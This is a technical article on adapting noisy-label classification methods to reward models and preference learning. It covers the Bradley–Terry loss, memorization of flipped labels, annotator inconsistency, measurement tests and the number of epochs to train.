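# Applying noisy-label learning methods from classification to preference learning and reward models

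## Background: wrong labels in classification and in pairwise comparisons

Learning from noisy labels is the study of how to train a classifier when some of its training examples have the wrong label. Most of its methods come from image recognition, where a photograph of a wolf may be labelled as a husky because of a web query or a hurried crowdworker. Reward models can also be trained on wrong labels. A reward model is a language model that gives a response a scalar score. Developers train it on comparisons (also called preference pairs), each made up of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label marking which response somebody preferred. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses those scores to train a chatbot, so what the reward model learns from wrong labels can affect the chatbot's behaviour.

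Researchers have therefore tried the image-classification methods on comparisons. Whether a method still works depends on what counts as a wrong label, which is less obvious for a comparison than for a photograph.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual way to build a reward model. Developers add a small linear layer to a language model to turn its internal state at the last token into one number, the score. The model scores the two responses separately. The training loss depends on the margin m, which is the score of the response labelled as preferred minus the score of the other. A negative margin means the scores contradict the label.

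The loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every item i a hidden strength pᵢ > 0 and sets the probability that a judge prefers i to j at pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, pᵢ = exp(rᵢ), turns this into

P(i preferred to j) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function.

The difference between two scores is thus the log odds that a labeller prefers one response to the other. Fitting the scores by maximum likelihood gives the Bradley–Terry loss for one comparison:

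loss = −log σ(m) = log(1 + exp(−m)).

The loss is 0.69 at a margin of zero, about 0.05 at a margin of 3 and about 3.05 at a margin of −3. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the loss, which depends only on the differences between scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences and warns that the model is useful for its simple loss rather than for capturing every source of variation in preferences.

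Direct preference optimization (DPO) applies the same loss directly to the policy, the language model being trained, without a separate reward model. The score of a response becomes β log(π/π_ref), where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the policy and a frozen reference model give to the response, and β is a scaling constant. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang et al., 2025) treats reward models and DPO together because a method for handling label noise that uses only the margin works for both.

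### Fitting random labels, and fitting patterns first

The classification methods rest on two findings about neural networks. The first is that networks can fit labels that have no pattern. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, with a random one. A standard image network still reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but its accuracy on test images was 9.8%, no better than guessing. On ImageNet, which has over a million images and 1,000 classes, a network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. Random labels slowed training only by a small constant factor. The labels had to stay the same from one epoch (a full pass over the training data) to the next, and the networks began to fit them only after several epochs.

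The other finding concerns the order in which networks learn. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a small network for one epoch from each of 100 random starting points. With real images, the network classified many examples correctly nearly every time and others incorrectly nearly every time, as one would expect if it first learns patterns that only some examples fit. When random noise replaced the images, the differences between examples were about as large as chance alone would produce. Enlarging the dataset also increased training time far more for noise than for real data, because new real examples partly repeat the patterns in the old ones.

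In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) observed both findings in one training run on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random. At first the network predicted the true class even for many of the mislabelled images, but later it learned to predict the wrong labels. Early learning is the phase in which a network fits patterns shared by many examples before it fits individual wrong labels. Memorization is fitting a training label that the model would not have predicted without training on that example.

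That definition is counterfactual, so testing it directly requires retraining the model without the example. A measure that needs no retraining is the share of mislabelled training examples on which the model predicts the wrong label. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, point out that this share has a chance level, because a model can predict the wrong label through an ordinary mistake. This happens occasionally with ten classes, but with two responses it happens at every mistake, since a model that misjudges a flipped pair agrees with the flipped label even if it has never seen the pair.

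Liu and colleagues prove that correct labels dominate training at first and wrong labels later, even in a linear classifier separating two clouds of points, provided the data have nearly as many dimensions as there are examples. A similar mechanism applies to comparisons. The gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss weights each comparison by σ(−m), where m is the margin. At the start all margins are near zero, so every comparison has a weight of about one half and the correctly labelled majority determines the direction of the updates. Now suppose that 10% of the labels are flipped and that the model has learned to score every pair three points apart in the right direction. A correctly labelled pair has a margin of 3 and a weight of 0.05, while a flipped pair has a margin of −3 and a weight of 0.95. The total weight of the flipped pairs is now more than twice that of the correct pairs. If the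 model has enough spare capacity, it will start to fit the flipped labels one by one.

This argument is by analogy. Arpit and colleagues worked with small image networks that started from random weights, whereas a reward model starts as a pretrained language model and often sees each comparison only once, so the pattern needs to be tested separately in reward models.

Most of the methods exploit early learning. Small-loss selection trains only on the examples with the lowest current loss, which it assumes are correctly labelled. *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) trains two networks at once and updates each on the small-loss examples chosen by the other, to guard against confirmation bias, in which a model reinforces its own errors by selecting its own training data. Early-learning regularization keeps every example and adds a penalty that holds predictions near a running average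 of the model's earlier predictions. The remaining methods do not depend on early learning. They estimate a noise transition matrix, which gives the probability that each clean label is recorded as each observed label, and use it to correct the loss.

### Two labels that trade places

In image data, some classes are more alike than others, so labellers confuse cats with dogs more often than with trucks. A transition matrix can record these differences, and for ten classes it covers 90 possible confusions. Han and colleagues test a kind of noise called pair flipping, in which all the wrong labels for a class come from one similar class.

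A comparison has two possible labels, "the first response is better" and "the second response is better". These describe the order of the responses rather than their content, so swapping the responses swaps the label. A labeller who tends to pick the first response might err on 5% of the pairs where the first is better and 25% of those where the second is. If a coin toss decides the order, the better response is equally likely to come first or second, so the matrix reduces to a single flip rate (the probability that a pair's recorded label is the reverse of the clean one) of 15%.

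Nishimori and colleagues prove a more general version. Their noise model has two error rates, one for pairs where the first response is better and one for pairs where the second is. They show that for any scoring rule that changes sign when the responses are swapped, as a difference of two rewards always does, the expected loss is the same as under a single flip rate equal to the weighted average of the two. In their worked example, the first response is better in 80% of pairs, and labellers always label those correctly. They mislabel half of the remaining 20%, so the overall flip rate is 10%.

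The reduction is convenient, but the average can obscure which pairs have flipped labels. As one example of one-sided noise, Nishimori and colleagues describe an annotator who prefers GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's regardless of quality. Shuffling the order of the responses leaves all of this annotator's errors on the pairs where GPT-4 wrote the worse answer, and a reward model may well be able to recognise GPT-4's style.

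Noise levels from image papers are also misleading for comparisons, which have only two labels. If an experimenter replaces 40% of the labels with uniformly random ones, some replacements are correct by chance, so 36% of the labels end up wrong with ten classes but only 20% with two. Han and colleagues report good results on images with half the labels wrong. With ten classes and evenly spread errors, the true class still outnumbers each other class nine to one. In comparisons, a flip rate of 50% leaves no information, so those results have no counterpart there.

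### Errors, chance choices and disagreements

A photograph of a wolf labelled "husky" is clearly a mistake, but when one labeller in five prefers response B, it is much less clear that anyone made one. The labeller may have made an error, such as misreading the prompt or clicking the wrong button, and only then is the label flipped. The label may instead be a chance choice, because the two responses are so close that the same person would choose differently tomorrow. Or it may reflect a disagreement, because the labeller has a settled preference that most others do not share.

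The literature does not consistently distinguish annotation errors from disagreements between annotators. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) groups fatigue, subjectivity and task ambiguity together as causes of annotation errors. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) separates errors from disagreements, but uses "disagreement" for cases where annotators rank two responses the same way and differ only in how good or bad they rate them. A claim that a method "handles noisy preferences" can therefore mean different things.

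Chance choices are the easiest to quantify because the Bradley–Terry model already includes them. The table below gives the share of labels that go to the less likely choice at several true margins, first with no errors and then with a 10% flip rate added. The last column gives the fraction of those minority labels that are flips.

| True margin | Minority labels, no errors | Minority labels, 10% flip rate | Of these, flipped |
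|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 40% | 15% |
| 1 | 27% | 32% | 23% |
| 2 | 12% | 20% | 45% |
| 3 | 5% | 14% | 69% |

On close pairs a surprising label is nearly always a genuine choice, while on clear-cut pairs it is usually a mistake. This matters for any method that detects errors by looking for labels with low probability under the model. The genuine choices are also worth keeping, because the model learns a margin of 0.5 from a 62-to-38 split. If a cleaning method reverses the 38%, the labels become unanimous and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows without limit.

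Chance choices can make up a large part of a dataset. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels from the Bradley–Terry model with no annotator error added, and 33.6% of them marked the response with the lower true reward as better. The percentage depends on how far apart the simulated rewards are.

Human labellers are inconsistent too. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 of their own comparisons after three days, with their earlier answers hidden. They chose the same side 68% of the time overall, 73.9% where they had first called one response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is too small to estimate the gap between those two rates precisely. If people chose their more frequent answer with the same probability p for every pair, and the two sessions were independent, agreement would be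 p² + (1 − p)², so 68% agreement corresponds to p = 0.8. One label in five would then go against the person's own more frequent choice, even if nobody made a mistake.

The same arithmetic applies to agreement between people, which papers often cite as a sign of how noisy their labels are. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, labellers agreed 72.6% of the time. Two labellers would agree about this often without making any errors if each independently picked the more popular response 84% of the time, so the 27.4% disagreement rate is not the share of labels that are wrong. For pairs of similar outputs, there may be no correct answer to recover, as *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) noted about its own comparisons.

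Annotators also often disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual annotations behind two public datasets. After setting aside cases where nobody had more than a slight preference, they found that annotators preferred opposite responses in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. They then read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes, allowing several per pair. Length was the most common cause, appearing in 38% and 44% of cases respectively, and about a fifth involved a prompt that the two responses had reasonably interpreted in different ways. The cause closest to flipped labels, errors in a response that one annotator may catch and another miss, played a part in only 14% and 24%.

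When Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models on these datasets, the models favored one response about as strongly on pairs where annotators disagreed as on pairs where they agreed, even when the training data included every individual annotation.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) accepts that if somebody chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, one can often treat this as a weak preference and train on it, as the Bradley–Terry model does. But the same inconsistency appears when a person has no preference and answers because the task demands it, or when the choice depends on the wording or the order of presentation. In two datasets of human ratings, the paper found that inconsistent answers leaned in a particular direction. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6%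 of prompts. This figure does not transfer directly to pairwise comparisons, but it is evidence against assuming that inconsistent answers average out.

### One label per pair, and errors that follow the content

A single label does not show whether the labeller made a mistake, guessed or had a clear preference. Several labels per pair would help to distinguish mistakes from close calls, but most preference data do not have them. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), most comparisons went to a single labeller, and only 10–20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool. The InstructGPT team likewise had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each, to save money. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four exceptions, MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM, which supply several judgments per comparison.

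The labels are also not always independent. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine responses at a time, and each ranking yielded a comparison for every pair of responses in it. If a labeller puts the best of nine responses last, all eight comparisons involving that response have flipped labels. These comparisons are consistent with the rest of the ranking, so checking for contradictions will not find them.

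Errors also depend on the pair. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* leaves out the unreliable "slightly better" judgments and tests its models on the 291 clearer pairs. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead models this dependence. In its model, the labeller first makes a Bradley–Terry choice, and the recorded label then flips with a probability that varies with the content of the pair and the relation between the two responses. A single flip rate for the dataset cannot describe this instance-dependent noise, so researchers have to estimate a rate for each pair, usually from the one label it has.

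Instance-dependent noise also weakens the case for relying on early learning. Baygorrea and Gomes assume that a wrong label depends only on the true class. They note that the inputs then contain no structure from which a network could learn the noise, so the network has to memorize the wrong labels to fit them. Preference errors, however, can depend on the answers being compared. If labellers tend to pick the longer answer even when the shorter one is better, the wrong labels share a visible feature across thousands of pairs. A network that fits shared patterns first will then learn the preference for length early, along with the other patterns.

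## Measuring whether a reward model memorizes flipped labels

A reward model that agrees with 95% of its training labels may have learned general patterns, memorized individual labels, or done some of both. An experimenter can tell these apart by flipping a known subset of the training labels and checking after every epoch how many of the flipped labels the model agrees with.

### The flipped-pair test

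The test needs one training run and a dataset whose labels are mostly right.

1. Set aside a few thousand comparisons as a held-out set and leave their labels alone.
2. Reverse the labels of a random share of the training comparisons, say 20%, and keep a copy of the originals. Do this once, before training, so that every epoch presents the same flipped labels.
3. After each epoch, switch off dropout and score all the training and held-out pairs.
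4. Record the accuracy on the flipped pairs against the recorded label, the accuracy on the same pairs against the original label, and the accuracy on the held-out pairs.
5. Record the accuracy on the unflipped training pairs too, and the average margin in each group.

A comparison has only two possible labels, so on the flipped pairs, a reward model's accuracies against the original and flipped labels add up to 100%, apart from ties. An image classifier can also predict a class that is neither the original nor the assigned label. When Baygorrea and Gomes mislabelled 80% of a set of handwritten digits, such predictions peaked at 36% of the mislabelled images, around epoch 16. A reward model cannot make such predictions, so held-out pairs are needed to estimate how much of its agreement with the flipped labels is ordinary error.

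If the model is right on 70% of held-out pairs, the chance level is about 30%, and only the excess over 30% is memorization. Baygorrea and Gomes rescale the excess so that it runs from 0 to 1:

κ = (M − M_chance) / (1 − M_chance),

where M is the share of mislabelled examples on which the model predicts the recorded label. They compute the chance level from the network's predictions on the training set. For comparisons, the held-out error rate can take its place. If M is 65% and held-out accuracy is 70%, κ is (0.65 − 0.30) / 0.70 = 0.5.

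The correction can matter for images too. In one condition, 40% of the images of each digit carried the label of the next digit up. After one epoch, the network's predictions matched 21.0% of the wrong labels, but the chance level was 19.4%. The uncorrected measure passed 10% at epoch 1.8 on average, and the corrected one at epoch 6.9. The chance level is even higher for reward models, so a paper that reports only the share of flipped labels the model fits will overstate memorization.

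Some of the original labels in a real dataset are also wrong. If 15% are wrong, about 15% of the artificial flips turn a wrong label into a right one. The held-out labels have the same error rate, so comparing the flipped pairs, scored against their original labels, with the held-out pairs is still fair. The sample should be large enough to detect small gaps. With 2,000 flipped pairs and M near 30%, the standard error is about one percentage point.

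Flipping only pairs in which the shorter response won imitates annotators who favour longer answers, which random flips do not. But the model may then agree with the flipped labels because it has learned to prefer length rather than because it has memorized them. Applying the same flipping rule to some held-out pairs separates these explanations, since only a learned preference for length would carry over to new pairs. Baygorrea and Gomes ran a similar control by drawing new wrong labels for their test images. Their information-based measure of memorization stayed near zero on those images while it rose on the training set.

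### What memorization looks like in a classifier

In the same study, Baygorrea and Gomes trained a small network, with two hidden layers of 512 units, on the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They chose each wrong label with equal probability from the nine incorrect digits, trained for 200 epochs and repeated every condition ten times. As a reference pattern, the table gives averages for two corruption rates. The early test accuracies are the best from each run, reached at about epoch 5 or 6.

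| Accuracy on | 20% wrong, early (epoch 5) | 20% wrong, epoch 200 | 40% wrong, early (epoch 5) | 40% wrong, epoch 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled images, recorded label | 3% or less | 97.9% | 3% or less | 98.0% |
| Mislabelled images, original label | 96.3% | 2.1% or less | 95.7% | 2.0% or less |
| Clean test images | 97.3% | 85.5% | 96.5% | 65.9% |

At epoch 5, the network predicts the true digit for mislabelled training images almost as often as for test images, so the wrong labels have had hardly any effect on its predictions for those images. It has fitted a tenth of the wrong labels by epoch 11 or 12 and half by about epoch 20. Test accuracy peaks before this, then declines as the network fits more of the wrong labels.

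A reward model that followed this pattern would produce less dramatic curves. With 70% held-out accuracy, its agreement with the original labels of flipped pairs would start near 70% and then fall below the held-out curve. A growing gap between the two curves would indicate memorization.

A model can memorize wrong labels without losing held-out accuracy. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on four-digit additions with 5% of the answers wrong. By step 4,000, the model gave the correct sum for nearly all the mislabeled additions, and its accuracy on them closely matched its accuracy on held-out additions. After step 5,000, it switched to the wrong answers, and by the end of training it reproduced nearly all of them while still solving nearly all the held-out additions.

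For about half of the wrongly labelled additions, Du and colleagues could read the first digit of the correct sum from the third of the trained network's four layers, even though the final layer produced the memorized answer. The network had memorized these exceptions without losing its ability to add. They expect this to stop holding at higher noise rates. Still, a steady held-out score doesn't prove that a model has ignored its flipped labels.

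The order of learning can also reverse. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports arithmetic experiments in which accuracy on the wrong labels rose before accuracy on the correct ones. This happened both in models with too few parameters to fit the data and in models with more than enough, and among the latter, larger models memorized faster. The paper attributes the reversal to full-batch training, in which every update uses the whole dataset and a wrongly labelled example can influence the update more than a correct one. Reward models train on small batches and start from pretrained weights, so the result may not carry over, but it is still worth measuring the order of learning in a reward model before using a method that depends on it.

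Pretrained language models have so far behaved more like the image networks. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reviews earlier work in which BERT, an older language model, went through phases of fitting, settling and memorization when fine-tuned on noisy labels to find names in text. It also covers evidence that LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices, resists label noise better than full fine-tuning at noise rates of 20–60%. The proposed reason is that the small matrices have less capacity to memorize. A flipped-pair test on a reward model trained with LoRA may therefore understate how much the model would memorize under full fine-tuning.

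### Indirect evidence from large reward models

The evidence on whether large reward models memorize flipped labels is only indirect. Several groups have deliberately corrupted preference labels, but they report accuracy on clean comparisons, not on the corrupted pairs after each epoch.

An experiment in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) comes closest to testing for memorization over repeated passes. It trained Llama-3.1-8B for five epochs on HelpSteer2, with some of the labels replaced by random ones. The labels also grade how strong each preference is. With half of them random, the model scored 75.7% on RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, compared with 84.3% without added noise. With all of them random, it scored 53.2%, close to guessing. In the half-random run, the model may have ignored the random labels, or it may have memorized them without losing much accuracy, as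 the addition models did. Clean benchmark scores cannot show which happened.

*PaTaRM* (2025) reports that the best RewardBench score of ordinary Bradley–Terry models fell steadily as the flip rate rose from zero to 20%, and that at 50% the models performed at chance. Because these are the best scores reached at any point in training, they don't reflect any later decline, which is where harm from memorization would appear.

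*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) compares reward models with 350 million to seven billion parameters, trained on four public datasets with 30% of the labels flipped. The 350-million-parameter model kept 89% to 95% of its peak accuracy, depending on the dataset, and a one-billion-parameter model kept 90% to 95%. Llama-2-7B kept 79% to 95%, less than either smaller model on every dataset, as one would expect if larger models memorize more. The chat version of Llama-2-7B doesn't fit this pattern. On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, it kept 93%, the most of any model, but its developers had already trained it on part of that dataset. These scores are from the end of training, and the four models differ in more than size, so the comparison does not establish whether size increases memorization.

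A model trained with DPO can partly fit a preference label and still rank the two responses in the opposite order, so its rankings can understate how far it has fitted flipped labels. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found that DPO rarely reversed the order in which a language model ranked two responses, even on its training data. They ranked responses by their probability under the trained model, but the DPO loss depends on how far those probabilities have moved from the reference model's. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a log probability 20 below the other's, and training narrows the gap to 10. With β = 0.1, the margin is now 0.1 × (20 − 10) = 1, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.31, even though the model still ranks the pair in the wrong order. Reward models are trained without a reference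 model, so this resistance to reversing a ranking does not apply to them.

*No Preference Left Behind* (2024) does use the DPO margin. In the older language models GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B, margins on majority preferences grew during training, while margins on minority preferences stayed negative and kept falling. A model in the early-learning phase would behave this way, but so would a model whose data contained the same comparison with both labels, because no scoring rule can fit both. In the test above, each flipped pair appears with only one label, which makes it easier to memorize.

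### Counterfactual memorization

A more direct approach is to compare models that trained on a pair with models that did not. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, did this for ordinary preference data with no planted errors, and they know of no earlier study of memorization in reward models. Their measure, counterfactual memorization, is defined for each pair as

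CM = E[p(y⁺ ≻ y⁻) | pair in the training data] − E[p(y⁺ ≻ y⁻) | pair not in the training data].

Here y⁺ is the response the user preferred, y⁻ is the other one, and p(y⁺ ≻ y⁻) is the logistic function of the margin. Each expectation is an average over several trained models. If models that trained on a pair give the recorded choice an average probability of 0.95 and the others give it 0.90, CM is 0.05, and the pair was easy to predict without training on it. If the averages are 0.90 and 0.30, CM is 0.60, and the models predicted the choice mostly because they had trained on the pair.

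The flipped-pair test estimates a similar difference for a whole group of pairs, using other held-out pairs in place of models trained without the group. Counterfactual memorization gives a value for every pair but requires many training runs. Verhoeven and colleagues trained 25 reward models on each of two datasets, with every pair included in the training data of 20 models and left out for the other five. The datasets were PRISM, with about 58,000 comparisons of responses from 21 language models, and Community, with about 137,000 comparisons of responses from a single model. All the reward models started from Llama-3.2-1B and used LoRA, which trained about 2% of the parameters.

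The second average uses only five models, which limits its precision. The split also limits precision because it kept all of a user's comparisons together, to prevent one user's tastes from leaking between training and test data. A model that didn't train on a pair therefore didn't train on anything else from that user, so part of the measured difference may come from learning the user's general tastes. Verhoeven and colleagues reply that CM varied far more within users than between them.

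The training curves show memorization even without the 25-model comparison. The training loss dropped sharply at each epoch boundary in run after run, and the drops continued in five runs extended to ten epochs. In the first epoch, every batch consists of pairs the model has not trained on, so the training loss approximates the loss on new data. From the second epoch on, every pair is a repeat. If the model had learned only general patterns, the loss would change smoothly from one epoch to the next.

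Validation accuracy was highest after one epoch, at 65% on PRISM and 72% on Community, and fell to 63% and 69% after three. Verhoeven and colleagues deliberately trained for three epochs to study memorization past the best stopping point. These losses are small compared with the second-epoch collapse that *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on a language model, attributes to memorization.

Repeating the experiment with a three-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.2, in fewer runs, changed the results little. Accuracy rose slightly on pairs in the training data and barely improved on unseen pairs, so counterfactual memorization was slightly higher. The larger model memorized largely the same pairs as the smaller one. These results agree in direction with the low scores of Llama-2-7B in the label-flipping experiment, but a comparison between one and three billion parameters is weak evidence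 about reward models ten or a hundred times as large.

### Correct labels are memorized too

Verhoeven and colleagues found that memorization in reward models concentrated on easy pairs. Accounts of label noise often treat memorization as something that happens mainly to wrong labels, which would imply that it concentrates on doubtful pairs. They trained small networks to predict the memorization measures from properties of each pair, and one of the strongest predictors was the user margin, or how clearly people had preferred one response to the other. On PRISM, where users scored responses from 1 to 100, the probability that the models gave to the recorded choice rose steadily with the user margin for pairs in the training data, but for other pairs the margin made little difference except at the extremes.

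A user who gives one response 90 and the other 10 probably didn't click the wrong button, so most of these memorized labels are likely correct. The Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so a model can lower it by pushing the scores of a correctly ranked training pair further apart, whether or not that helps with new pairs. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) describes something similar on the pairs with the strongest preferences, where the training loss quickly fell to zero and the model learned surface patterns.

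The link with the user margin on PRISM calls for caution because the loss for that dataset included a term based on the users' own scores, which may have produced part of the link. The Community models showed the link without such a term, although the researchers had to infer the user margin there from how different people judged the same responses. The predictors explained only 39% of the variation in CM on PRISM and 33% on Community, and these relationships are only correlational.

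The models had learned to favour long answers, answers that complied with the request and the style of certain chatbots. Exceptions to these patterns, in which the user preferred a brief answer, a refusal or an answer from a generally unpopular chatbot, tended to have high counterfactual memorization. Flipped labels would tend to have it too, but a user may have had good reason to prefer the brief answer, so high counterfactual memorization is poor evidence that a label is wrong.

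The flipped-pair test should also track the unflipped training pairs, because most of the memorization can occur there. In a hypothetical run, 20% of the labels are flipped and held-out accuracy is 70%. Without memorization, the model would agree with about 70% of the unflipped labels and 30% of the flipped ones. After several epochs, it agrees with 90% of the unflipped labels and 60% of the flipped ones. These increases of 20 and 30 points show that it memorizes a flipped label more readily. But 80 of every 100 training pairs are unflipped, so memorization explains the model's agreement on about 16 unflipped pairs and only 6 flipped ones, and removing every flipped label would leave most of the memorization in place.

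### Damage that accuracy does not show

Accuracy counts only whether the margin has the right sign, so it can miss changes in the margin's size. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained two reward models on HH-RLHF with up to half the labels flipped. The models were DeBERTa-v3-base, a text encoder with 86 million parameters, and Gemma-2-2B, a language model with two billion. At a 10% flip rate, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. DeBERTa's accuracy stayed above 61% up to a flip rate of 30% and reached chance only at 50%. The average margin shrank much sooner. Wu estimates from a fitted curve that it halved at a flip rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma.

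Some shrinkage is what a model should learn from noisy labels. If the clean probability that one response wins is p, and a fraction ε of labels is flipped at random, the recorded labels favour that response with probability

p′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

A true margin of 3 corresponds to p = 0.95. With 20% of labels flipped, p′ is 0.77 and the margin that best fits the recorded labels is 1.2. With 40% flipped, that margin is 0.4. The margin keeps its sign at every flip rate below 50%, so accuracy need not change. By this formula, margins halve at a flip rate of 25% for very close pairs and 15% for pairs with a true margin of 3. DeBERTa's halving point lies inside that range. Gemma's lies above it, so its margins shrank less than the formula predicts, and the curve alone does not show why.

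Smaller margins on held-out pairs are therefore not a sign of memorization, and can even be an improvement. Shen and colleagues also saw predicted probabilities move towards 0.5 as they flipped more labels. Models trained on the original labels of UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-labelled comparisons, were overconfident, so flipping 30% of the labels reduced the calibration error (the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies) from 0.183 to 0.086.

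Wu tested how flipped labels affect a reward model's ability to pick the best of several responses, using 200 prompts with 64 candidate responses each. Each model trained on flipped labels selected the response it scored highest, and the model trained on unflipped labels then scored that selection. The benefit of choosing from more candidates shrank as the flip rate rose and disappeared at 50%. Noise that only shrank all score differences by the same factor would not have had this effect, because the order of the responses would have stayed the same. The corrupted models' own scores for their selected responses still rose with the number of candidates, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

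Part of the damage came from the model favoring longer responses. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with unflipped labels to 0.39 at a flip rate of 50%. As random flips weaken what the model learns about quality, biases that do not depend on the labels have more influence on the ranking.

The effect of flipped labels also depends on which pairs are flipped. When Wu flipped 30% of the labels, flipping the pairs with the largest margins left the reward signal mostly intact, while flipping those with the smallest margins nearly destroyed it in both models. Since people are most likely to be inconsistent about close pairs, a test that uses only random flips may make a reward model look more robust than it would be with real annotators.

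The flipped-pair test makes this kind of damage easier to find because the experimenter still has the original labels and can train a reference model on them. Wu compared corrupted and clean models pair by pair with McNemar's test, which checks whether one model is right where the other is wrong more often than expected by chance. This comparison reliably detected corruption at flip rates of 20% or more. Detecting it at 10% required several training runs with different random seeds.

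## Choosing how many epochs to train

Developers usually train reward models for a single epoch to avoid overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new data. If flipped labels cause the overfitting, stopping after one epoch is a defence against label noise. Otherwise, stopping that early may give up useful training for little protection.

### Where the one-epoch convention comes from

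*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, describes training a six-billion-parameter reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. The model was trained for only one epoch because it quickly overfitted when trained for several, and its validation loss clearly worsened. Changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference.

The model overfit within a single pass when the team shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset. A ranking of K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 36 for the longest rankings of nine, and each response could appear in K − 1 separate updates. The team then kept all the comparisons from one prompt in the same batch and averaged their losses, so that the model scores each response once and is updated once for the whole ranking. This took less compute, and validation accuracy and loss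 both improved greatly. Lambert adds that the averaging stops prompts with many responses from dominating the loss.

At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) also typically trained for a single epoch in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, with models of up to 52 billion parameters. When describing the training setup, they mention a benefit of this choice but not a reason for it. Since every batch is new, the learning curve also shows how accuracy grows with the size of the dataset. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so fresh data kept helping, but this result doesn't measure the effect of repeating old data.

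Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, cite both papers and Meta's report on Llama 2 as examples of training for one epoch, which they say is done to avoid overfitting. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of how reward models favour long responses, instead trained its reward models until validation accuracy stopped rising, which usually took one or two epochs. Accuracy did not fall significantly in runs that continued for five epochs.

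That result can be consistent with InstructGPT's because one concerns accuracy and the other loss. Suppose a model ranks 70% of held-out pairs correctly, with a margin of 0.85 on those and −0.85 on the rest. Its predicted probabilities are then well calibrated, and its average loss is 0.61. If more training triples every margin, accuracy stays at 70% but the loss rises to 0.84, which is worse than the 0.69 of a model that gives every response the same score. A rising validation loss can therefore mean that the model has become overconfident rather than worse at ranking.

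The InstructGPT team found a similar gap when fine-tuning language models on written demonstrations. Validation loss was lowest after one epoch, but the team trained for 16 epochs because people preferred the results.

### Mixed results from a second epoch

*Command A* reports that reward models collapse on a second epoch over the same data, and describes training them in two stages on different data. The first stage is one epoch on about four million lower-quality comparisons, relabelled by an ensemble of reward models. The second uses about 350,000 high-quality comparisons, smaller batches and a much lower learning rate. Pairs where the ensemble contradicts the human annotation go into the first stage, so the most doubtful labels don't influence the final updates.

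The labels in this recipe are target probabilities, 0.999 for a trusted comparison and 0.5 for a trusted tie. With a target t, the loss is lowest at a margin of log(t / (1 − t)), which is 6.9 for 0.999 and zero for a tie, so pushing the scores further apart raises the loss. *Command A* gives no figures for the collapse and does not compare the recipe with ordinary training for two epochs.

Malik and colleagues compared different numbers of epochs. They started from two language models, Tulu 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and used two datasets. The Tulu data has about 270,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4o, and the Skywork data has 80,000 drawn from existing preference datasets. The table gives average scores on RewardBench 2, where a model usually has to pick the one correct response out of four.

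| Base model and data | Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, Tulu data | 0.000001 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B, Tulu data | 0.000003 | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B, Tulu data | 0.00002 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B, Skywork data | 0.000003 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Tulu data | 0.000003 | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

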